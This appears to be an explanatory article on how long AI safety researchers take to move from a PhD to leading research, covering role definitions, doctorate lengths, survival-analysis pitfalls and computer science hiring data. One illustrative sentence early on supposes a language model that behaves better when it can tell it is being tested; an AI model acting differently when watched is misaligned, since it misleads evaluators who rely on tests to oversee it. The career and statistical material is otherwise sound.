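# How long it takes to go from a PhD to leading AI safety research

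## What it means to lead research, and the stages before it

People who work in AI safety try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether the systems pursue aims their developers never intended or people misuse them. The technical work ranges from experiments on current models to mathematical and conceptual research on future ones, and universities, AI companies and non-profit institutes employ people to do it. Many of these researchers hold a PhD, and some go on to run a project, a team or a whole organisation. How long that takes after the PhD matters to students choosing a route and to funders who would like more leaders soon, and it depends a good deal on what counts as leading.

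### Leads, contributors, managers and principal investigators

Shah's *FAQ* (2021) gives advice to people who want to work on AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. It divides technical researchers into research leads, who generate agendas, and research helpers, who carry out the projects that leads propose and need less experience. Later writers of career advice prefer "contributor" to "helper". They describe a research lead as someone who generates research ideas and discards most of them, decides how to respond to results, and directs other people's work on the remaining ideas. A research contributor mainly carries out research whose direction someone else sets.

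Suppose a group suspects that a language model behaves better when it can tell that someone is testing it. The lead decides whether the idea is worth half a year of work, which experiment could disprove it, and whether to run another experiment or drop the idea if the first result is ambiguous. The contributor builds the test environment, finds the bug that made the first result ambiguous, and reruns the experiment. According to *AI safety technical research career review*, leads in experimental work program less than contributors but need more theoretical understanding and stronger "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Contributors need to be very good at programming and software engineering. Leads still have to be competent at execution, because people learn which ideas work by trying many of them, and someone who only has ideas rarely gets far in such a technical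 field.

A manager hires people, keeps projects on schedule and helps staff do their work well, and can do all of this for a programme that somebody else designed. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field, says that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. A principal investigator (PI), usually a professor or group leader, is formally responsible to a university and its funders for a research group and its grants. Most PIs are also research leads, but in a large group an experienced junior may lead a whole project while the PI signs the reports.

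Shah wrote that lead roles typically go to people with a PhD in AI or a similar subject, but that extensive research contributions can substitute for the degree and that several leads had no PhD. For people with a PhD, "time to leadership" means the years from receiving the degree to the first post or project in which they are a research lead. It is zero for someone who already directs other people's research at graduation.

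### Title, budget, agenda, juniors

Researchers seldom get all the outward signs of leadership at once. The following cases are invented but ordinary.

A new assistant professor is a principal investigator (PI) from the first day but may have no students until the university's next admissions round. A postdoc whose fellowship covers her salary and computing costs controls a budget but has no staff or permanent post. A doctoral student in his final year has developed a research direction that people at other universities recognise as his, while his advisor still holds the grant. An engineer at an AI company supervises three newer colleagues but has no research agenda of her own, because management chose the programme's aims.

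A research lead sets an agenda and directs other people's work. A CV shows neither very clearly, and job titles are much easier to date. The same person can count as a leader at graduation or several years later, depending on which sign of leadership you use.

### From student to founder

A PhD student works under an advisor, normally a professor. In many well-run groups, students start on projects that older students or postdocs direct and later take on their own questions, so they can make some of the transition from contributor to lead during the degree.

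A postdoc is a temporary research post between the PhD and a permanent or tenure-track post (the word also refers to the person who holds it). The postdoc works in a PI's group, sometimes with wide freedom and sometimes on a grant whose aims the PI set in the application. A tenure-track post is a faculty post that leads to a decision on permanent employment, usually after five to seven years. In the United States, tenure-track faculty start as assistant professors and are normally PIs from the start. European universities and research institutes also appoint group leaders, often for a fixed term, with their own budget and staff. The doctoral pipeline is the sequence from starting a PhD to running a research group, and it takes considerably longer than the PhD alone.

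Outside the university, a PhD graduate often begins as a research scientist in a company or institute. Some research scientists choose their own questions and others work on an agenda set by senior staff, so the title is a poor guide to independence. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship programme for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It reported that frontier AI companies separate safety research from the work of building its results into products. The companies fill the product jobs largely with engineers they already employ, so a new PhD from outside has a better chance of getting a research job.

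A team lead directs the work of several researchers and, depending on the company, may also choose what they work on. A founder starts an organisation and can lead its research as soon as somebody funds it, without needing an appointment committee's approval. Nobody has to pass through all of these stages. People go straight from a PhD to a company, and a person can found an institute without having done a postdoc.

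### The length of the doctorate

There are good figures on how long a PhD takes, at least in the United States. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistical agency, tries to survey everyone who receives a research doctorate from an American university. Its *Survey of Earned Doctorates* for the academic year from July 2023 to June 2024 covered 58,131 people, of whom 91.5% responded. The 58,131 included 2,595 people who received doctorates in computer and information sciences. According to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, their median time to the degree was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from the start of graduate school, and their median age at the doctorate was 30.8.

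Much of the gap between 5.7 and 7.0 years comes from master's degrees, which 73% of these graduates held. NCSES counts programme time from the start of the master's if the student took it at the same university in the same field, or if the doctorate required one. A master's taken elsewhere and not needed for admission counts only towards the longer figure. NCSES's *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate* gives the same measures for other subjects from which people might enter AI safety.

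| Field of doctorate, US, 2024 | Median years from start of doctoral programme | Median years from start of graduate school | Median years from bachelor's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 5.3 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Physical sciences | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Engineering | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| All fields | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.6 |

Computer scientists spend as long in the doctoral programme as physical scientists do, but they take a year longer from entering graduate school to finishing the PhD, presumably because more of them do a separate master's first. All these medians exclude students who dropped out.

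British and continental doctorates are nominally shorter. UKRI, a major British public research funder, usually supports full-time doctoral students for three to four years. Under the terms of the University of Bristol's *PhD studentships*, for example, these students are not university employees and live on an untaxed stipend. The research councils' minimum stipend was £20,780 in 2025/26. On the continent, students usually complete a master's degree before starting a doctorate, and in some countries, including the Netherlands and Sweden, universities then commonly hire them on a salary. Practice varies. After a survey of leaders at 217 universities in 37 countries, Times Higher Education's *Doctorates more professionalised, candidate status still unclear* still described candidates' status as unsettled.

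The European University Association's Salzburg Principles, shared norms for doctoral education, also give three to four years full-time as the rule. Many candidates take longer. In an association survey of 311 institutions, reported by Times Higher Education, 34% of candidates had not finished within six years, though many of those had probably dropped out.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the American median of 5.7 years. Three to four years is a norm or a funding period, and the 34% includes people who will never finish, whom the American median leaves out. A European who spends two years on a master's and four on a doctorate has also done six years of graduate study, compared with seven for the American computer scientist, so the difference is smaller than the lengths of the doctoral programmes suggest.

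### How long it takes to learn to lead

Contributors learn some of what they need to become leads during the PhD. One published estimate, by a researcher who did a PhD and recommends doing one, is that people typically need around five years to gain the skills and experience of a research lead. The five years cover learning in any setting, including a PhD, so adding them to the 5.7 years of an American PhD would probably count much of the same time twice. The estimate is a judgement from experience and is not based on tracking when a group of researchers became able to set an agenda.

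The argument for about five years is based on how often a researcher gets feedback. A person who tests research ideas alone may need half a year to find out whether an idea was good, so they get perhaps ten lessons in five years. An experienced mentor can often tell in a single conversation that an idea leads nowhere, and can explain why. A student who brings the mentor an idea every week gets far more lessons in the same time, learns to predict the mentor's judgment, and eventually begins to disagree with it for good reasons. If this is right, the time needed should vary a lot with the quality of supervision. It should also vary with the subject, since experiments in some areas produce results within days.

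People in the field disagree about how much of this a PhD provides. Critics say that many advisors reward publication over clarity and honesty, and that their students pick up bad habits that are hard to break. Defenders reply that even an ordinary research group trains people in practices that self-taught researchers often neglect, such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating a run with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. But universities also select strong applicants, so it is hard to know how much the degree added. Defenders also admit that a PhD in general machine learning teaches students to predict whether a project will work, but gives them little practice in judging whether the result would matter for safety.

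### Why the interval matters in AI safety

Employers in the field report that they have too few senior people to supervise the junior ones. Organisations interviewed by MATS Research held back from hiring even when they had the money, because the quality of supervision drops when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors. They picked candidates who needed hardly any supervision, and so turned away promising people who might have become senior later. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Some of these people go without a mentor for each year that a capable researcher waits to take on juniors.

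The shortage is widely agreed on, but the evidence for it is limited. MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of interview impressions, and it chose the organisations based on its own view of the field. The 2026 review also cites research by BlueDot, but it relies heavily on the same interviews, so the two sources are not independent. The review found only anecdotes about founders and organisational leaders. MATS Research found that technical organisations currently most want people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda, but a majority expected people who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shortage of supervisors than for a shortage of people with agendas, though a research lead in the full sense provides both supervision and an agenda.

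The wait also matters because AI may advance considerably in the meantime. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do scientific research without human help. It is properly a probability distribution over many years, but people often reduce it to a single date, usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Someone who hears that advanced AI will "probably" arrive within a certain period may then plan as though it will arrive at the end of that period, even though the forecast includes some chance that it will arrive much sooner. Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they have different levels of capability in mind. Advanced AI may arrive before a person now starting a PhD has had time to lead research, but the research they do along the way can contribute sooner.

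## How to measure the time from PhD to leadership

To measure time to leadership, a researcher has to decide which events mark the start and end of the period, whose careers to include, and how long to follow them. Researchers can reasonably make these choices differently, and their figures are then not comparable.

### Starting and stopping the clock

The obvious starting point is the year the PhD was awarded. Universities publish it for nearly everyone, and it doesn't depend on how the career later turns out. But for someone who finished a physics PhD in 2012 and moved to AI safety in 2021, the measured time would include nine years before they did any safety research. Measuring from entry into AI safety avoids this, but entry is gradual (a reading group, then a workshop paper, then a job), and people would have to date it from memory.

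Studies of large publication databases often start from a person's first paper. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (2026), for example, counts the years from a physicist's first publication until the physicist qualifies as a PI. Many people publish before they graduate, so this interval can include part of the doctorate. For AI safety, the best starting point is probably the award of the PhD, with the date of entry into the field as a second variable to allow separate results for late entrants.

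Students who already direct other people's work when they graduate have a time of zero, and a study should publish their share of the cohort. Leaving them out would remove the fastest people and make the wait look longer. Recording negative times for those who led before graduating would keep more information, but the standard methods for time-to-event data don't allow them. People who never finished a PhD have no start date. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a write-up of interviews with people in the field, includes three who had dropped out of PhD programmes. If such people become leads, a study should measure their time separately, starting when they entered the field.

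The choice of endpoint matters more. A first post as assistant professor or team lead is easy to date but, as noted earlier, doesn't reliably show who sets the agenda. Tenure is even easier to date, and *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) measures the years from PhD to tenure. But tenure is a late endpoint, because most professors have already run a group for years when they get it.

A computer can count last-author papers, but they can be badly misleading about when someone became a leader. In many sciences the head of the group is the last author on a paper, and the physics study counts anyone with at least three last-author papers as a PI. *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition* (2024) follows 5.8 million biomedical authors in OpenAlex, an open database of publications. Of those who had ever been last author, about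 62% first held that position in the year of their first paper of any kind. Hardly anyone runs a laboratory that early, and the study treats the result as a sign that the database mixes up or splits authors' records. In AI safety, last authorship would also mislabel some people as leaders, since a sole author is also the last author, and a mentor who advises a fellowship project for an hour a week may be listed last too.

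The milestone closest to leadership as defined earlier is the first project in which the person chose the question and directed at least one other researcher's work on it. A study would have to get this date by asking the person, and preferably a colleague too. It could also record when the person first held a lead title, and comparing the two dates would show how well the title date approximates the project date.

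### Whose careers, and for how long

A study should select its cohort by something that was already true at graduation. Starting from today's leads and looking up their PhDs selects people by their outcome instead. Including everyone with a PhD in machine learning avoids this, but most of these people never meant to work on safety, so the share who become safety leads would be tiny and would be a poor guide to the prospects of someone who does mean to. A workable compromise is to include everyone who had published at least one AI safety paper by the time of their degree. This misses people who move into safety later, who may well be slower or faster to become leads than the rest.

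Follow-up ends on the same calendar date for everyone, but a person's record can end earlier. For anyone not known to have become a lead, the researcher records the last date on which there is evidence that they were still a contributor. If that evidence is a CV last updated in 2023, the person's record ends in 2023 even if the study runs to 2026. These people are censored cases because they may have become leads after their record ended, or may still do so, but the researcher hasn't observed it.

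A study also needs to define leaving research. It could count people as having left once they have spent two years outside AI safety research, and date the departure from the start of that period. Under that rule, someone who moves to product work at an AI company has left, even if they lead a team there. Leaving is a competing outcome, meaning an event that prevents the event being studied or changes its probability. In medical studies the competing outcome is often death, which is permanent, but a researcher who leaves for a start-up or a ministry can return. The method below stops following people at their first event, so a study should report returns separately.

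### Ten invented graduates

In an invented cohort of ten people who receive PhDs, four become leads, after 1, 2, 3 and 5 years. Three leave research, after 1, 2 and 4 years. The other three are still contributors when last seen, at 3, 4 and 6 years.

The average time among the leads is (1 + 2 + 3 + 5) / 4 = 2.75 years. A student who hears this figure may expect to be leading within three years. We need the cumulative incidence to find what share of all ten had become leads by each year. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains how to calculate it in two steps.

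The first step is to estimate the share of the cohort still waiting, meaning those who have neither become leads nor left. In year 1, one of the ten people observed becomes a lead and one leaves, so 8/10 = 80% are still waiting. In year 2, two of the remaining eight become leads or leave, which reduces the share to 80% × 6/8 = 60%. In year 3, one of six becomes a lead, which reduces it to 60% × 5/6 = 50%. Another person can no longer be tracked after the end of that year. This doesn't lower the percentage, since that person may well still be waiting, but it leaves only four people under observation. One of them leaves in year 4, so the share still waiting is 50% × 3/4 = 37.5%. Another can no longer be tracked, which leaves two people under observation.

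The second step is to multiply the share of people still waiting at the start of each year by the fraction of observed people who become leads that year, then add up the results.

| Year | Under observation | Become leads | Leave research | Last seen | Still waiting at start of year | Added this year | Cumulative incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% × 1/10 = 10% | 10% |
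| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% × 1/8 = 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% | 60% × 1/6 = 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% × 0/4 = 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% × 1/2 = 18.75% | 49% |

After five years, an estimated 49% of the whole cohort have become leads. The median time to leadership is therefore more than five years, and it may be undefined, because perhaps fewer than half will ever lead.

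The last row is somewhat unreliable because by year 5 only two people represent the 37.5% still waiting, so a single promotion raises the estimate by almost 19 percentage points, from 30% to 49%. Four of the ten had become leads by year 5, four had not (the three who left and the one still a contributor at year 6), and the outcome for the other two is unknown. The true share is therefore between 40% and 60%. The 49% estimate assumes that the two people who could no longer be tracked had the same prospects as those who could.

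### Four errors and their traces in the data

The most common error is to count only the people who succeeded, which produces the estimate of 2.75 years in the example. A sign of this error is that everyone in the dataset has a date of becoming a lead. Collections of interviews with successful researchers have this problem by design, though their advice may be useful.

Ignoring the people who left is a subtler error, since the study may otherwise look careful. If we delete the three leavers and repeat the calculation with the other seven, 71% have become leads by year 5. If we keep the leavers but treat them as censored, as though they could still become leads but we had lost track of them, we get 67%. This second calculation uses the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to handle censored data. The method works well when people drop out of view for reasons unrelated to their prospects, but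 someone who has left research is much less likely to lead it. The 67% estimates how many would have become leads if nobody had been able to leave.

This error is easy to detect if the study also reports departures. Applying the same method to departures, with new leads treated as censored, gives 41% who have left by year 5. Added to the 67% who have become leads, that makes 108% of the cohort, even though some people are still waiting. The correct calculation gives 49% who have become leads, 32.5% who have left and about 19% who are still waiting, which adds up to 100% apart from rounding.

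Ignoring censoring can bias the result in either direction. If we drop the three people who had not yet become leads when last observed, four of the remaining seven are leads, or 57%. If we count those three as failures, four of ten are leads, or 40%. Counting such people as failures tends to make recent graduates look less successful than earlier ones. Dropping them tends to make recent graduates look faster, because the slower ones are not yet leads and so are left out.

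The last error is specific to young fields. A list of leads made in 2026 can include people who received their PhDs in 2022 only if they took four years or less. It leaves out their classmates who will take seven. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it also distorts early data on new diseases. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) gives the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in that group whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within five days, even if the disease usually takes much longer to kill.

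Corrections for truncation are limited by how long people could have been observed. If nobody in the sample could have been observed for more than four years, the data can show how times are distributed among people who take up to four years, but not what share of people take longer. Seaman and colleagues add that a smooth curve may fit the observed years perfectly and still be wrong about the later ones.

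When the field is growing, a survey of new leads overrepresents people who got there quickly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. If yearly cohorts of PhDs also doubled every three years, and half of each cohort took three years to become leads and the other half six, the true average would be 4.5 years. But a survey of everyone who became a lead in 2026 would give an average of only 4 years, because the three-year people would come from the class of 2023, which would be twice as large as the class of 2020 that supplied the six-year people. These numbers are invented, but the effect on real data can be large. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite a finding that ignoring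 truncation (the omission of delays that haven't ended yet) can understate an average delay by up to 50% when an epidemic grows fast and the delays are long. They recommend following people forward from the first event where possible, which here means tracking a graduating class instead of looking back from a year's new leads.

This error makes the time to leadership seem shorter with each graduating class. The time could also really be getting shorter, since a growing field needs more leads. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing classes after the same number of years, such as the shares of 2018 and 2022 graduates who became leads within four years.

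### Two studies of the same astronomers' job market

Flaherty (2018), in *The Leaky Pipeline for Postdocs*, measured how long astronomers took to get from a PhD to a tenure-track job. He used a public website where astronomers post rumours about faculty jobs to find people hired into tenure-track posts at American universities and colleges in the hiring seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. He confirmed each hire by a web search and looked up the year of the PhD. He left out jobs at national laboratories, people who already had a tenure-track post and anyone with a PhD from before 2000. The remaining 245 astronomers were hired an average of 4.9 ± 0.3 years after their PhDs.

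This is a good measure of how long recently hired astronomers had waited, but not of a new PhD's prospects, because the 245 astronomers counted were all hired. The measured time also ends at the hiring decision, and Flaherty notes that people hired soon after the PhD may start a year or two later.

Flaherty tried to work out who had left the job market. Women in the sample had waited 4.2 years after the PhD to be hired and men 5.3, and he built a simulated job market to explain the gap. Each year 30,000 simulated PhDs entered and employers hired 10,000, which matches the real ratio of roughly three astronomy PhDs to one faculty job. The chance of being hired depended on the years since the PhD, and he adjusted it by hand until the simulation reproduced the men's waiting times. He then looked for a change that would reproduce the women's. A rising share of women among new PhDs barely changed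 the result. A preference for hiring women worked only if employers favoured them tenfold, but that would have made 70% of assistant professors women, and the measured share was 26%. The simulation fitted if women left the job market at three to four times the rate of men. When many people leave each year, few remain to be hired late, so most of those who are hired have waited only a short time.

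The mechanism is sound and applies to AI safety, where the average wait among leads may be short because many people left. But Flaherty did not observe any departures, and he himself showed that a different pattern of leaving, with a minimum share leaving each year, fitted the waiting times equally well. Data on hires alone therefore could not establish how many people left or when.

In *Gender and the Career Outcomes of PhD Astronomers in the United States*, Perley (2019) took the complete lists of PhD graduates that 28 American programmes had published for 2000 to 2012 and traced each person's career through CVs, university pages, social media and papers. Of 1,063 graduates, 672 had found long-term posts in astronomy by late 2018, 273 had left the field and 118 were still in temporary jobs. He estimated that twelve years after the PhD, 65% have a long-term post, 27% have left and 8% are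 still in temporary jobs. Women left at 1.03 times the rate of men, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.34, which rules out Flaherty's factor of three or four.

Among people with long-term posts, Perley's average was 4.86 years for men and 4.41 for women. These are close to Flaherty's 4.9, but Perley also reports that about a third of the cohort had no such post after twelve years. Perley's milestone was broader, however, because it included staff scientists and posts outside the United States. If he had accepted only tenure-track professorships at American universities with the highest level of research activity, he would have counted 152 people instead of 672.

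In his data, astronomers still waiting for a long-term post in the eighth year had about a 20% chance of getting one that year, comparable to that of a postdoc in the fourth. Few found a post after the seventh year because few were still waiting by then.

A study of AI safety would need to change some of Perley's decisions. When he could no longer find people online, he generally assumed that they had left astronomy after their last paper, but a safety researcher who joins a company may stop publishing and still lead a team. He also counted ambiguous jobs as long-term, which was reasonable for astronomers because very few left the field afterwards. A "research scientist" at an AI company could be a lead or a contributor, and assuming either would largely determine the result.

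### What data exist for AI safety

No known survey or dataset measures the time from PhD to leadership in AI safety, though a funder or company may have an unpublished one. Several published sources come close to measuring it.

MATS, the fellowship programme mentioned earlier, surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds in 2024. Of those alumni, 72 (46%) replied, and a fifth of the respondents, about 14 people, had PhDs. The survey covers jobs, publications and collaborators, but not the year of the PhD or the date of a first lead role. MATS has also reported that around 10% of its alumni co-founded AI safety start-ups. Co-founding a start-up is closer to leadership, but the figure comes without dates, so it can't be used to calculate the time since a PhD.

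A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented. Respondents from recent cohorts had also had far less time to publish. Seven of the ten from round 4.0 had published something since the fellowship, compared with a third of the eighteen from round 8.1. The analysis counts a missing answer as a "no", so some of those counted as unpublished may have published.

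*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics, who had worked in the field for an average of 4.4 years. Only six had ten years or more. These figures measure experience to date, and 27 of the respondents were students. Because so few had long careers in the field, a list of leads drawn from such a group could include hardly anyone who needed ten years in it to become a lead. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* covers demographics, personality and opinions.

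The missing study could largely copy Perley's. It would start with public lists of PhD graduates from, say, 2014 to 2022 and keep those who had published on AI safety before receiving the degree. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) assembled 6,442 papers and 20,690 authors from both fields, which would help to find them. For each person, the study would record the dates of the PhD, the first lead title, the first project that the person chose and someone else worked on, any departure, and the last reliable evidence. Finding the project date would require a short questionnaire. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a table of 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026, could help to check when an agenda began, though such tables presumably over-represent agendas that caught on.

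Researchers would have to put the most effort into tracing the graduates who are hardest to find. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) linked PhD graduates to records of their later careers, and in mathematics and computing it matched 81% of the class of 2012 but only 61% of the class of 2019. If graduates without a visible career are more likely to have left the field, a study that drops them will overstate the share who go on to lead.

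The other difficulty is sample size. If a study with complete follow-up of 300 people estimated that half become leads within some period, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way. With 100 people, it would be about 10. The field has some 600 full-time technical staff, many without a PhD, so one graduating year can't supply samples this large. The study would have to pool graduates from a decade in which the field changed a great deal, and those with the longest records would have entered when there were hardly any AI safety groups to join or lead.

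## From PhD to a first faculty post

An academic post in AI safety is usually a post in computer science, and hiring records for computer science are much better than any for AI safety. Based on those records, people who reach the tenure track at a well-known American department do so an average of roughly one to two and a half years after the PhD. Only a minority of new PhDs take this route.

### The hiring season

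American departments recruit assistant professors once a year, mostly in the same months. Liu (2025) describes the usual calendar in *2022-2023 US CS Faculty Job Hunting Experiences*. He went through it before joining the University at Albany.

| Stage | Usual months | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application | October to January | The candidate sends a CV, research and teaching statements, and usually three letters of recommendation |
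| Video interview | December to March | The committee checks a longer list of people for fit and interest |
| Campus visit | January to April | The candidate gives a one-hour talk and meets the faculty, the chair and the dean |
| Offer and signing | February to May | The two sides negotiate salary, teaching and research money |

Ramdas's *Checklist for faculty job-hunting in Stat/ML* recommends drafting application statements in August, because graduate students find it hard to write like a faculty member. According to *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search*, a candidate's notes on the 2023–24 round, the University of Washington's deadline was 15 November, about a month before most others, and most departments start reading applications by late December. Some departments skip the video interview and invite candidates straight to campus.

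The campus visit takes one or two days. In Liu's example it starts with breakfast with the department chair at 8 a.m. and ends after dinner at 8 p.m., and nearly everyone the candidate meets writes a review, sometimes including the students. Strong candidates make several of these trips. *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search* describes a search with seven, plus one to a research laboratory. *My 2020 Academic Job Search Experience*, a diary of an earlier search, shows how the stages overlap. On 17 December the candidate received an invitation to a full interview. The first two full interviews, at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL, took place at the end of January. Soon afterwards, one university sent a rejection and two others sent invitations. At least some European universities evidently recruit on the American calendar.

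An offer typically arrives between two weeks and two months after the visit. The candidate then negotiates start-up funds, which pay for students, equipment and computing until the new professor wins outside grants. The candidate, the chair and the dean can go through several rounds of negotiation before the university sends a formal letter. The outcome affects how soon a new professor can direct anyone. For example, one university in the 2023–24 round offered to fund five students throughout the tenure track.

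Liu ranks research direction and the potential to raise money above publications and letters. Many advertisements name an area, such as AI or computer systems, and people outside it generally have no chance. An AI safety researcher's chances therefore depend on how many departments advertise in an area that their committees think includes safety work. Committees also want to know which government programmes a candidate would apply to, and the candidate's funding plans for the first semester, the first two years and the first five years. These questions test some of the abilities a research lead needs, and a person who has only carried out an advisor's projects will struggle to present a five-year agenda.

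Universities hire on a yearly cycle, so missing a round or failing in one adds a year. Liu applied in November 2022 and signed in May 2023. American universities normally start teaching in late August or September, so even a successful November application takes about nine or ten months to lead to a job. A student who finishes in February 2026 without having applied anywhere must wait for the round that opens that autumn, which leads to posts starting in autumn 2027, about a year and a half after the PhD.

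A good candidate can also fail for reasons unrelated to research. Liu knows someone whose interviews stopped halfway because the department's budget changed, and someone else who got an offer from a dream department after higher-ranked candidates declined. In the 2024–25 round, according to the University of Chicago, many top departments froze hiring or changed their priorities after the season began.

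### Signing first and starting later

Some people sign a contract before they finish the PhD and ask to start a year later. Liu did this, or something very close to it. He signed as a doctoral student in May 2023, received his PhD that year, and spent a year as a postdoc at the University of Chicago. Deferring gives a new professor time to finish old papers, try a new area or learn from another group, without the main risk of a postdoc, that no permanent job follows.

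The deferral delays the title by a year but may not delay leadership much, since a postdoc with a job waiting has little reason to work on someone else's agenda. It also makes the wait harder to measure. A person like Liu can appear in the statistics as a new PhD who went to a tenure-track job, as a new PhD who became a postdoc, or as a postdoc who became a professor, depending on who fills in the form and when. The share of new professors who come from postdocs therefore overstates how many needed a postdoc to get the job. Nobody seems to have published a count of deferrals, so the size of the error is unknown.

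### Where new computing PhDs go

NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex* covers 2,256 people who received their doctorates in 2024 and reported their plans. Of these, 19.6% had a definite postdoc or similar training post, compared with 16.0% in NCSES's 2023 table and 16.4% in its 2022 table. Another 56.5% had a definite job of some other kind. Of those jobs, 63.0% were in industry, down from 71.0% in 2022.

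The tables don't directly give the share who went straight to a tenure-track post. They report a tenure-track figure of 61.4% for 2024, which must be a share of the academic jobs. A footnote appears to define it as a share of everyone with a definite job, but only 30.3% of those people were going to work in academia at all. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a report from the body that advises the US government on science, treats the 2023 figure as a share of academic jobs too.

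This group is therefore 56.5% × 30.3% × 61.4% = 10.5% of everyone who reported plans, or about 237 people. The same calculation gives 8.6% for 2023 and 8.4% for 2022. Converting the other figures to shares of everyone who reported plans makes the years easier to compare.

| Plans at graduation, US computer and information sciences | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc or other training | 16.4% | 16.0% | 19.6% |
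| Tenure-track post | 8.4% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Industry, including self-employment | 44.5% | 43.1% | 35.6% |
| Any other job | 9.8% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Still looking for work or study | 18.6% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| Other plans | 2.3% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| People reporting plans | 1,977 | 2,037 | 2,256 |

The estimate of one in ten is fairly robust. It leaves out the 13% of that year's graduates who didn't report their plans. If none of them had a tenure-track post, the share would fall to 9.1%. Among graduates in computer science alone, excluding information science and related subjects, the share was 9.3%. Women were more likely than men to take a tenure-track post, at 14.5% against 9.1%.

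The recent rise in academic destinations is harder to interpret. Universities may have become more attractive or hired more, but the fall in industry jobs and the rise in people still looking suggest that a weaker company job market contributed. If someone takes a postdoc because companies aren't hiring, we can infer little from it about their chances of becoming a professor. Three years are also too few to establish a trend.

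### Who gets the posts in research departments

A tenure-track post is not always a research leadership post. Many colleges appoint tenure-track professors mainly to teach, and their departments may have no doctoral students. The Computing Research Association's yearly Taulbee Survey covers hiring in a narrower group, the North American departments that award doctorates in computing. The hiring data in the *Taulbee Survey 2025* were collected between October 2025 and February 2026.

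CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports where 218 new assistant professors came from, according to their departments. Of these, 82 (38%) had been recent postdocs, 74 (34%) came from another university, and about 37 (17%) came directly from a PhD. That is a little over two recent postdocs for every new PhD. Some of those who moved from another university must have done a postdoc earlier, so the share with any postdoc experience was probably well above 38%.

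This seems inconsistent with the 237 people who went straight to the tenure track in 2024, partly because many departments didn't report. The 101 departments that reported on their searches for assistant professors filled 303 posts. If 17% of those posts went to new PhDs, these departments hired about 52 of them. The National Academies put the number of American departments awarding computing doctorates at more than 275. If all of them hired at the same rate, they would take about 140 new PhDs a year. The remaining hundred or so people probably took tenure-track posts at colleges without doctoral programmes, or abroad. This rough calculation compares 2024 graduates with 2025 hires, but it suggests that the chance of going directly from a PhD to a post with doctoral students is closer to one in twenty than one in ten.

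The departments had tried to fill 388 assistant professor posts, so 85 searches (22%) had failed or were still open. When departments explained unfilled posts of all ranks, 46% said candidates had turned down their offers, and 21% said they hadn't found anyone who met their goals. A few strong candidates probably collect several offers each, and some departments run out of time to approach the next person on the list. This helps people who have offers negotiate, but it doesn't mean that jobs lack applicants.

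The number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% between 2024 and 2025 in the 89 departments that had reported every year since 2020, though it was still 20% higher than in 2020. The numbers of associate and full professors also fell, so promotion can't account for the whole decline. Departments nevertheless expected to have 11.5% more assistant professors a year later. Such plans are not very reliable, because a hiring freeze can cancel them mid-season.

 

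### What a postdoc adds and what it costs

Postdocs used to be less common in computer science. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) covers 2,659 professors at 205 North American departments, using lists from 2011. Of those whose first assistant professorship began after 2002, 28.1% had done a postdoc, compared with 15.5% of those who started earlier. These figures can't be compared directly with the 38% for 2025, because they include anyone who had ever done a postdoc, while the Taulbee Survey records where people came from.

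Way and colleagues also examined how much a postdoc helps candidates. They built a model that matched each year's new professors to that year's posts, then added information about the candidates one item at a time to see how much the predictions improved. The prestige of the candidate's PhD department relative to the hiring department helped most, followed by the number of papers, adjusted for subfield. Once the model included these, adding postdoc experience on its own did not significantly improve the predictions. Way and colleagues concluded that a postdoc helps mainly by giving people time to publish more.

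If so, a student who already has a strong publication record gains little from a postdoc. But everyone in the data had become a professor, so the model can only show whether a postdoc leads to a job at a more prestigious department, not whether it helps someone who would otherwise get no job at all, as it may have helped Ramdas. He applied straight after his PhD and got no interviews. He applied again after a three-year postdoc, this time together with his partner, and got 25. One person's experience proves little, and the market may have changed in those three years.

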